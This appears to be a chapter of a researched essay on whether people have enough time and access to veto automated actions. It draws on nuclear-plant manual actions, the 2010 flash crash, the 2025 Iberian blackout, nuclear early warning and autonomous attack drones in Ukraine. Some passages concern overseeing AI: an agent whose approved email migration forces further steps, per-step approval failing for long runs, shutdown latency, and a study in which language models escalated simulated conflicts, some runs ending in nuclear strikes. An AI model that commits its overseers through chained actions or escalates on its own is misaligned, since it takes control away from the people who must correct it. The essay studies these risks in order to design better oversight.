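In industry, responding often takes minutes, because an operator may have to find a procedure, call a colleague and walk to a valve. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 report on fires at nuclear plants, separates diagnosis time from implementation time, which includes fetching equipment, travelling to the right place and checking that the action has worked.

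The report also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew completes an action within the time available in one of three attempts, the action is feasible but hasn't been shown to be reliable. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high rate of success.

In 2004, a panel of six specialists worked through imagined fires to find out how much spare time operators need to act reliably. In one, a fire threatens a plant's cooling-water system. Two operators go to separate rooms, one to disconnect the power to several valves and the other to close a valve by hand, and both stay in radio contact with the control room. The panel assumed that this had taken 24 minutes in practice, and each member estimated how much longer it would take in a real fire, considering smoke, water on the floor, trouble with the radios and differences between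 crews. Their estimates of the total time ranged from 1.25 to about 2 times the practice time and averaged about 1.5 times.

In a harder version, the fire has already closed three valves that should be open. The starting time was 32 minutes, and the panel's additions raised it to between 43 and 60. The members finally agreed that the time available should be at least twice the time an action takes in practice, partly so that an operator could notice and correct a mistake. An action that takes 24 minutes should therefore have at least 48 minutes available.

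The factor of 2 is based on expert judgement about people moving around a burning plant, and it may be wrong for someone reading a request on a screen. But the reasoning behind it also applies to permission requests. A practice run leaves out many things that slow people down in an emergency, and the NRC report notes evidence that operators can be optimistic about how quickly they will act.

### When a manual action counts as a safeguard

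Even when a procedure calls for a manual action, safety engineers have to show that people can perform it in time before they may "credit" it, meaning count it as a safeguard in the safety analysis. This test is relevant to veto windows because a system with a veto window proceeds unless someone refuses, just as a dangerous process at a chemical plant continues after an alarm unless an operator stops it.

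NRC guidance for nuclear plants sets two basic conditions: the time available must exceed the time required, and operators must be able to act correctly and reliably in the time available. The company responsible for the plant calculates the time available from how the plant would behave. It estimates the time required by breaking the task into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump.

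The company must also justify a margin between the two times. One acceptable margin is the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible error. If the margin is limited, for example under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and the company should check its estimate in at least two ways.

The company then times its crews on a simulator of the plant's control room. The average crew must be no slower than the estimate, and every crew must finish within the time available with the margin included. If the action fails this test and the company can't find a better manual strategy, it should consider automation, according to the guidance.

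American engineers have had a standard for deciding whether an operator or an automatic system should start a nuclear plant's safety equipment since at least 1984. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes that year's edition as a set of simple timing requirements, with conservative margins, for making this decision early in a design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), also covers how a plant should track and document its time limits. The NRC cautions that engineers validated the time intervals in the 1994 edition on analogue controls, so the intervals may not be accurate for digital ones.

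When chemical and oil companies add up their protections against an accident, some don't count an operator's response to an alarm, while others assume that it makes the accident up to 100 times less likely, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). If a dangerous fault occurs once every ten years and nothing else prevents an accident, the first group would expect an accident every ten years, and the second as rarely as every thousand.

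Companies commonly count an operator's response to an alarm as an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that should work even if the others fail. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that this response has a 90% chance of success, which would make an accident ten times less likely.

There is some reason to doubt that operators can respond to safety alarms quickly enough. White, in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, reports that a disproportionate share of process accidents involved actions that went wrong or came too late. This doesn't show how often operators fail to respond correctly, since plants seldom record an accident when they succeed.

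### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not rely on the pilot to respond. It prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot has passed out during a hard turn, has become disoriented, or is concentrating on a target. Earlier systems warned the pilot to pull up, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may take too long to work out which way is up.

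Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It waits until almost the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would interfere with their work. By the time it is fairly clear that the pilot needs help, there is no time left to ask for permission.

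The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive and he survived.

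Pilots keep some control because they can override Auto GCAS, but its value depends on its working when they don't respond. Speed alone would not justify this design. An unnecessary recovery usually just spoils a manoeuvre, while failing to recover when necessary is fatal, and the people most at risk can accept that balance of risks before they take off. A weapon that fires by mistake may kill someone who never agreed to the risk, so the success of Auto GCAS is weak support for letting weapons fire without asking a human for permission.

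### Time scarce by nature and time scarce by command

A diving aircraft has to pull up before it hits the ground, but an employer or commander can also create a shortage of time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the first kind of scarcity inherent and the second induced. Their paper covers decision-support systems, which recommend military actions and leave the decision to a person.

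Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of such systems to choose bombing targets in Gaza. They rely on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose anonymous military sources said that automation had increased output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", or about one every 14 minutes, day and night. One source complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The targets themselves did not require this pace, and some reviewers reportedly spent only seconds on each.

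Induced and inherent scarcity of time have different remedies. A commander can relieve induced scarcity by lowering a quota, adding reviewers or giving each case a minimum time. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down where people make high-stakes judgements. If the scarcity is inherent, the choices are to detect the problem earlier, authorise a response in advance or accept the result of the default action.

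In many cases, people's choices are part of the reason time is short. A ship's crew has very little time to respond to an incoming missile, but their own navy chose where to send the ship and how many threats each operator must watch. A commander may also fear that giving reviewers more time would let an enemy with faster systems strike first. That pressure is real to the commander, even though it comes from choices made by both sides, who could in principle agree to slow down.

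### Does faster nuclear warning give leaders more time?

Amoroso and colleagues' main example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, and leaders have only part of that time to decide, because others must first detect the launch and interpret the data. AI might shorten those early stages. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns faster, and Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, quotes a US national commission that recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors.

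Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain time overall, because someone has to check the machine's reports, and they give three reasons why this would be slow. First, a system with an excellent record can still make a rare mistake, and one false report of an attack could start a nuclear war. Second, researchers have found that AI systems can make perceptual errors that a human would easily avoid, so experience with human error is a poor guide to finding them. Third, many AI systems are opaque, so finding out why one raised an alarm takes time.

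Suppose AI cuts the time needed to recognise a launch from four minutes to one, but officers need five minutes to check an alert from the new system instead of the one minute they needed with the old. Checking takes four minutes longer and recognition only three minutes less, so the leaders have one minute less to decide than before.

Checking is necessary. If a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. But the same arithmetic applies to older warning systems, whose alerts officers already have to check. The argument depends on how much *extra* checking AI would require, and Amoroso and colleagues estimate neither that nor the time AI would save. They say only that checking "may offset" the time saved or even exceed it, which seems right.

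The case for AI is strongest where it could save much more than a few minutes. One proposal is to use it to detect preparations before a launch. If that gave several hours' warning, people could easily spend an extra ten minutes checking it, though signs of preparation are weaker evidence of an attack than a missile in flight. AI might also speed up the checking by comparing an alert with data from other sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that governments should use AI to create more time for accurate and informed decisions. It also warns that states might rush to automate their responses, leaving everyone less time. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) takes the similar view that AI improves strategic warning but adds vulnerabilities that could raise the risk of accidental escalation.

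Faster software can't speed up every kind of confirmation. A satellite can detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. If leaders insist on confirmation from radar, an earlier satellite alert gives them more time to prepare but doesn't make the confirmation come sooner.

Timed exercises could settle much of this disagreement. Crews would face simulated attacks and false alarms, with and without AI, and researchers would measure how long they took to reach a justified judgement. The relevant results would be how much time leaders had left to decide after all the checking, and how often the crews were wrong.

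Policy also causes part of the shortage of time. A missile's flight time is fixed, but leaders have to decide within it only if they want the option of launching their own land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. A government that can rely on its submarines surviving an attack could wait. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, an assembly of Nobel laureates made proposals in 2025 for preserving decision time in a nuclear crisis. Giving up the option of an early launch could add far more time than a faster sensor. Defenders of early launch reply that the option helps deter attacks, and measuring response times cannot resolve that dispute about strategy.

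## Tight coupling: when one approval sets off many actions

A person can answer a permission request in time and still lose control if the action they approve starts others that nobody asks about. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how failures spread this way in nuclear plants, chemical works, dams and other hazardous systems. He described tightly coupled systems as having little slack: the process can't wait until someone attends to it, its steps must follow a fixed order, there is usually only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or staff to make up for a mistake.

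Perrow distinguished tight coupling from interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see or understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, since a decision in one department may have odd effects elsewhere, but its loose coupling usually gives people months to sort them out. Perrow expected the worst accidents in systems with both properties, because complexity produces failures that nobody foresaw and tight coupling spreads them before anyone has worked out what is wrong. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure either property.

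Tight coupling is also different from speed. Pouring a large concrete foundation is slow but tightly coupled. It can take all day, and once the first lorry has emptied its load, the others have to keep coming, because a long gap leaves a weak joint. A car's airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to give permission, but it doesn't set off anything else.

### How coupling weakens a permission

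Approving a single step can commit people to later steps they never saw. Suppose a software agent asks an administrator for permission to copy a company's email to a new server. She agrees, and the agent then redirects incoming mail, changes the staff's passwords and starts to close the old server. If it asks her again, she can refuse, but the mail is now split between two servers. Stopping may do more damage than finishing, so she sensibly approves a step that she would have rejected at the start.

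Many AI assistants ask for approval this way, one step at a time. The person approving may find each step acceptable even if they would have refused the whole sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that when models work by themselves for hours, days or weeks, monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track where the run is heading.

Coupling can also make a refusal irrelevant because other parts of the system have already acted. For example, an officer might refuse to let one drone return fire after the drones beside it have fired. The enemy will respond to those shots regardless of the refusal.

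A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one approved action starts two more after five seconds, each of those starts another two after five more seconds, and so on. The number of actions begun after t seconds, counting in steps of five, is:

N(t) = 2^(t/5 + 1) − 1

| Seconds since the first action | Actions begun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 31 |
| 30 | 127 |
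| 35 | 255 |

If a supervisor sees the problem after 10 seconds and her stop command takes 25 seconds to work, 248 further actions begin in the meantime. A stop that worked five seconds sooner would roughly halve the total. Refusing one action at a time does much less. If she instead blocks one of the four actions due to start at the ten-second mark, she prevents that action and the 62 that would follow from it, but the other 192 still go ahead.

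The outcome depends heavily on how many new actions each action starts. If the average is below one, the chain dies out on its own. An average of 0.5 gives two actions in total, including the first, and 0.9 gives ten. Above one, the chain can keep growing until something stops it or it runs out of things to act on.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and then quickly recovered much of the loss. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their final account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

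They traced the fall to one large investor's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the investor could have managed the sale manually or handed it to a broker, but chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same investor had combined manual trading with more cautious algorithms, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

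| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The algorithm starts to sell |
| 2:41 pm | High-frequency traders, whose computers had bought many of the contracts, start selling them too |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 pm | These traders' computers buy and sell over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rise by only about 200; the price falls 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's computer automatically pauses trading in the contract for five seconds |
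| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 pm | The algorithm finishes the sale |

The volume rule coupled the algorithm to the other traders' computers. As those computers passed the same contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, and the algorithm responded by selling faster, even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

The best moment for a human decision was before 2:32, when the trader could have set a minimum price. For roughly the next ten minutes, someone could still have cancelled the rest of the order. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts, so cancelling the rest would have prevented a lot of selling, though it might not have prevented the crash. In the final 15 seconds of the fall, nobody could realistically have understood the market and intervened, and the pause worked because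 the exchange had programmed it in advance.

The pauses that individual firms had built into their systems worked less well. When share prices moved sharply, many firms' computers stopped trading so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm, but it also removed a buyer or seller from the market. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes before.

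CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, criticized the official explanation, pointing out that the investor's sale made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders he didn't intend to carry out, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Both points concern how much the original sale contributed, but they don't change the timing of the last seconds or the fact that prices began to recover after the pause.

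### Price swings faster than human reaction

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, looked for much shorter crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases between 2006 and early 2011 in which, within 1.5 seconds, a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. Events shorter than about a second were much more common than the pattern of longer ones would suggest. Johnson and colleagues inferred that at this scale humans no longer take part and many machines compete only with each other. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that she is in trouble.

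Later work supports the finding about speed more than the explanation. Braun and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that in at least 60% of such events a single order caused the largest part of the price change. A big order can exhaust the offers at one price after another within milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to stop, but it does not require a chain reaction between machines. Many of the 18,520 events may therefore have involved little coupling, despite their speed.

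### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe's power system for over 20 years. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The Spanish government held its own inquiry, published as La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*.

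The fault was excessive voltage. Grid operators keep voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's energy that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Power stations can absorb it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors, which operators connect when voltage is high. If voltage rises too far, a power station disconnects automatically to protect its equipment. In Spain, many of the stations that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect.

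| Time (Spain) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April, 19:47 | Operators of a thermal unit in the south-west, scheduled to help control voltage the next day, declare it unavailable after a breakdown |
| 28 April, 12:03 and 12:19 | Two episodes of oscillation begin, with power and voltage swinging up and down across the grid |
| 12:26 | The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calls up a gas plant that needs 90 minutes to start |
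| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise across the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

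The three large losses occurred over about 21 seconds and amounted to 8% of mainland Spain's demand. Spanish investigators considered further disconnections likely from about 12:33:18, because by then the voltage had exceeded what power stations were required to withstand. No decision in a control room could have stopped the cascade after that.

Red Eléctrica's staff had been making decisions all morning. To calm the oscillations, they reduced exports to France and connected more lines. They also disconnected several shunt reactors because the voltage was swinging too low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the export and line measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Staff reconnected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. At 12:32, only about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time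 because they had to do it by hand.

They would have had to start before 12:32, but voltage was then falling and within its limits, so they had little reason to. The quickest power station available needed 90 minutes to start, so Red Eléctrica would have had to order it by about 11:00, an hour before the first large oscillation, to have it running when the voltage rose.

The clearest opportunity was therefore the evening before. After losing the unit in the south-west, Red Eléctrica kept another one running to control voltage, but only until 2 am. According to the BBC's *Spain's government blames huge blackout on grid regulator and private firms*, the responsible minister, Sara Aagesen, said the operator should have switched on another thermal plant but had calculated that it was unnecessary. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that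 Red Eléctrica denied any mistake and blamed power companies for absorbing less reactive power than they should have. An industry group for several of the companies replied that its members had followed the rules.

One more plant might not have been enough. The expert panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but the panel also found that several large conventional generators often failed to deliver what the operator required. Perrow had classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple. The Iberian grid was more complex, because a correct response to one problem helped create another.

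### Could autonomous forces start a "flash war"?

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that opposing autonomous forces could escalate into a "flash war", much as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash. One side's drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other side's systems would retaliate, and each response would trigger another before commanders understood what had started it. Neither side can test for this in advance because each keeps its software secret.

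The evidence so far comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes one about a crisis in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single exercise, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave, so it shows that specialists found the scenario plausible but doesn't measure how likely it is.

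In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. These models are now several generations old. The simulation moved forward one day at a time, so it tested whether the models were inclined to escalate but gives little evidence about whether they would do so too fast for a human to intervene.

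Sceptics can reply that armed forces differ from markets in ways that help humans keep control. Trades take effect almost instantly, but ships, aircraft and missiles need time to travel, which gives commanders time to act. Cyberattacks are an exception. Commanders also have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might start a war without their approval, and they can build in pauses. For instance, a drone could defend itself automatically but need a human's approval to attack the base that fired on it.

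Scharre answers that nobody can call a halt for both sides. An exchange can stop every trader at once because all the orders pass through its computers. If only one army pauses, it may lose forces while the other continues, so each has a reason to keep its pauses short. That reason is weaker for retaliation than for defence. A ship that waits before shooting down an incoming missile may sink, but waiting ten minutes before striking the missile's launch site will often be much less dangerous. A flash war would require both sides to automate retaliation as well as defence, and governments can keep automatic defences without automating retaliation. They could also agree on rules in advance. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972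 to prevent naval incidents.

### Slack, circuit breakers and stopping times

Engineers can loosen the coupling by adding slack. In the calculation above, if each action waited 20 seconds before starting two more, only three actions would have begun after 35 seconds, down from 255. The Iberian grid had very little slack. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but power stations only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The expert panel recommended keeping to the 420-kilovolt limit that other European countries use. It also found that some power stations disconnected below the voltage they were supposed to tolerate, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

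A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, so it has to measure the right thing. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell, which normally means there is too little generation. These schemes activated as designed on 28 April but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage, because it lightens the load on the lines.

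Breakers can also create new problems when they stop only part of a coupled system. After 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders found it harder to value a fund when trading in some of the shares it held was halted.

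A late refusal still has some value if people can reverse the action. The exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of 2010 because they had records of them and the money had not yet changed hands. A software agent can move files to a holding area for a week before deleting them. An explosion can't be reversed, so a weapon needs its safeguards before it fires.

If a chain of actions could still get out of control, the operator needs to know how long it takes to stop, and measuring this is the only reliable way to find out. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Staff had no quick way to shut it down, and they made the problem worse by removing new code from seven servers that were working properly.

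Few organisations publish how long their systems take to stop, but OpenAI did in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The models' output also stops if the central system fails.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. It is very short for a program that spends hours on a mathematical proof, but in the doubling example, 255 actions would have begun by then, even if someone had decided to stop the system the moment the first one started. The 35 seconds also excludes the time taken to notice the problem and decide to stop. If that took a minute, the total would be 95 seconds, and more than a million actions would have begun. Real software would probably hit some other limit first, but this is why a drill should measure time from when the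 fault occurs. It should also check what continues after the stop, since halting a model's output does not recall an email or stop a program that the model has already started on another machine.

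## Limited access: when the person cannot reach, see or stop the system

To control a system by answering its requests, a person needs three kinds of access. They need a link that carries the request to them and their answer back, the information to judge the request, and the means to refuse, including a working control and the authority to use it.

In the formula for causal weight, W = t × o × (h − f), a slow link lowers t. A link that fails after the request arrives, a broken control, or a rule against using the control lowers o. Poor information lowers h − f.

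### What a system does when it loses contact

Radio links fail all the time, so designers have to decide beforehand what the system will do without one.

| Behaviour | Typical example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A remote-controlled ground robot switches off its motors | It may block a road, or an enemy may capture it |
| Return | A camera drone flies back to where it took off | Something may be in the way |
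| Wait | An unmanned aircraft circles until the link comes back | It may run out of fuel |
| Continue | An attack drone flies on to its target | Nobody can call it off |

If the system stops, returns or waits when the link fails, it does nothing further that a person hasn't approved. The person keeps crude control but can't approve useful actions. If the system continues, the person's control depends on how much they had decided before the link failed. Someone who had already approved a particular action has still influenced the outcome, though they can no longer change their mind. The system makes any remaining choices on its own.

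### Attack drones under jamming

The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera. Radio noise can break the link to the drone, which was a serious weakness for much of the war in Ukraine. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), Ukraine began fitting short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 with AI for the last part of the flight, which engineers call terminal guidance, and began fitting longer-range fixed-wing drones with it in 2026.

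NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The pilot flew it towards a moving car, selected the car as the target, and saw a red flash on the monitor when the drone locked on. He then let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres.

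At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link holds and the design allows it, the pilot could use that time to steer the drone away from a child on the road. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can no longer intervene once the drone has locked onto its target.

Whether this matters much depends on how long the drone flies alone. Suppose the facts behind an approval change at a steady rate of r times a minute. The chance that they have changed after T minutes is:

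P(changed) = 1 − e^(−rT)

If conditions at the target change once every 30 minutes on average, the chance that they have changed since the pilot locked on is about 1% after 18 seconds and 63% after half an hour. The steady rate is a simplification, since a street changes much faster than an empty field, but if the lock is careful and the flight is short, the pilot's decision keeps most of its value.

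Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, uses the same idea. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version has a basic homing system, and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. Once the operator locks onto a target, the drone completes the attack even if it loses contact. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but doesn't classify it, so the operator has to judge whether the object is a tank or an ambulance before locking on.

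### How much do the drones decide for themselves?

Some drones also select the target without an operator. The best-documented attack of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They found that the drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none was transmitting. Unencrypted software on a small onboard computer showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

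The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station to look for propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. A person chose to attack a petrol station, which put civilians in danger, and the software selected what to hit once the drone arrived. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could have called the drone off. The evidence for how it selected its target is less direct, because it depends on what Ukrainian experts found in the code.

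CSIS describes a similar change in Russia's V2U drone. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision. That may be right, but V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved.

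The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones cut their own links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed the claim. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that operators had no video and that "everything it sees will be killed". The operators learned what the drones had hit only by sending others to look.

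News reports often call a drone "autonomous" without saying which decisions it makes. On 2 December 2026, Russian attack drones killed at least nine people in and around Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, as saying that jamming now blocks drones that use satellite navigation or radio control, so Russia was hitting the city almost at random with drones that guide themselves. A drone can find its own way to a city without being able to recognise anything in it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. That doesn't establish how many of the drones over Kyiv did so.

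The evidence is strong that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. Meduza reports that until now this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks. Drones also seem to be selecting targets themselves, but only experimentally. Russia has been testing this in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine has been testing it in occupied Crimea. One aircraft can have both capabilities. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, which a Ukrainian brigade flies with or without a pilot.

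### Distance and delay

Even a link that works perfectly can be too slow for a person to veto an action in time. If a message takes d seconds to travel each way and the person needs r seconds to respond, the veto window has to be longer than 2d + r seconds.

When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in February 2021, controllers on Earth could not have approved or refused any step of the descent in time. Radio signals took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground lasted about seven. When controllers received the signal that the descent had begun, the rover had already been on the surface for about four minutes, whether it had landed safely or crashed. A request for permission and the reply would have taken at least 22 minutes. Engineers therefore made their decisions months and years beforehand. They chose the landing site,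 mapped its hazards, and programmed the spacecraft to compare its camera images with the map and steer towards safe ground.

Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so underwater vehicles without a cable usually communicate by sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about 10 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. If a vehicle at that distance asks permission to cut a cable, and its operator needs 30 seconds to decide, the vehicle must be able to wait more than 50 seconds for an answer. Sound also carries very little data, so the operator may get a line of text such as "old cable, 90% certain" when they need live video. They could then answer in time but without a good basis for the decision.

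### When the reviewer sees only the machine's report

Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about a request except what the machine reports. If the machine sends the same report about a good request and a bad one, she can't treat them differently except by luck. Her ability to tell them apart is limited by how much the reports differ:

largest possible (h − f) = ½ × Σ |P(x | bad) − P(x | good)|

Here x is a possible report, P(x | bad) is the chance that a bad request comes with report x, P(x | good) is the same chance for a good request, and Σ sums over all possible reports. This is a standard result in statistics.

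For example, a machine might label each request "high confidence" or "low confidence" and show the person approving it only that label. If 90% of good requests and 70% of bad ones are labelled "high", she gets the highest h − f by refusing everything labelled "low". That stops 30% of the bad requests (h) and 10% of the good ones (f), a difference of 0.2. More training or time wouldn't help her, and a programmer could build the same rule into the machine and do without her.

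A reviewer without an independent source of information can still be useful, because she may weigh the same data differently from the system's designers. Suppose a machine sends 100 requests to attack, each with an accurate estimate of the chance that the target is legitimate. The estimate is 95% for 60 requests and 70% for the other 40. The designers considered a mistaken attack as bad as a missed opportunity, so the machine requests permission for any attack with an estimate above 50%. The reviewer thinks a mistaken attack is nine times worse, so she approves only requests above 90% and rejects the 40.

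| Estimate | Requests | Good | Bad | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 | Approves |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 | Refuses |

She refuses 12 of the 15 bad requests and 28 of the 85 good ones, so h is 80%, f is 33%, and h − f is 0.47. She would accept 108 missed opportunities to prevent 12 mistakes and missed only 28, but by the designers' standards she has made things worse. She has considerable causal weight even though she has no information that the machine lacks, which fits Douer and Meyer's finding that an operator's share rises when their threshold differs from the machine's.

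The argument from first principles is therefore partly wrong, because a reviewer who can't correct the machine's facts can still apply a different standard to them. She can do this only if the machine shows her its estimates. If it labels all 100 requests "target", she can only approve or refuse them all. Seeing the estimates doesn't protect her from wrong ones, and if her standard is just "above 90%", her organisation could set it in advance. A person is more useful when the right standard varies from case to case in ways that nobody has managed to write down.

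A reviewer who sees the original image is better placed to catch the machine's mistakes than one who sees only its label, even though the machine worked from the same image. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so a person may notice at once that a vehicle labelled "missile launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes.

It can be hard to know whether a second source is independent. Shortly before Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the first officer, whose instruments disagreed with the captain's, sensibly asked an air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's transponder, so the answer may only repeat a reading from one of the aircraft's own instruments.

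### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

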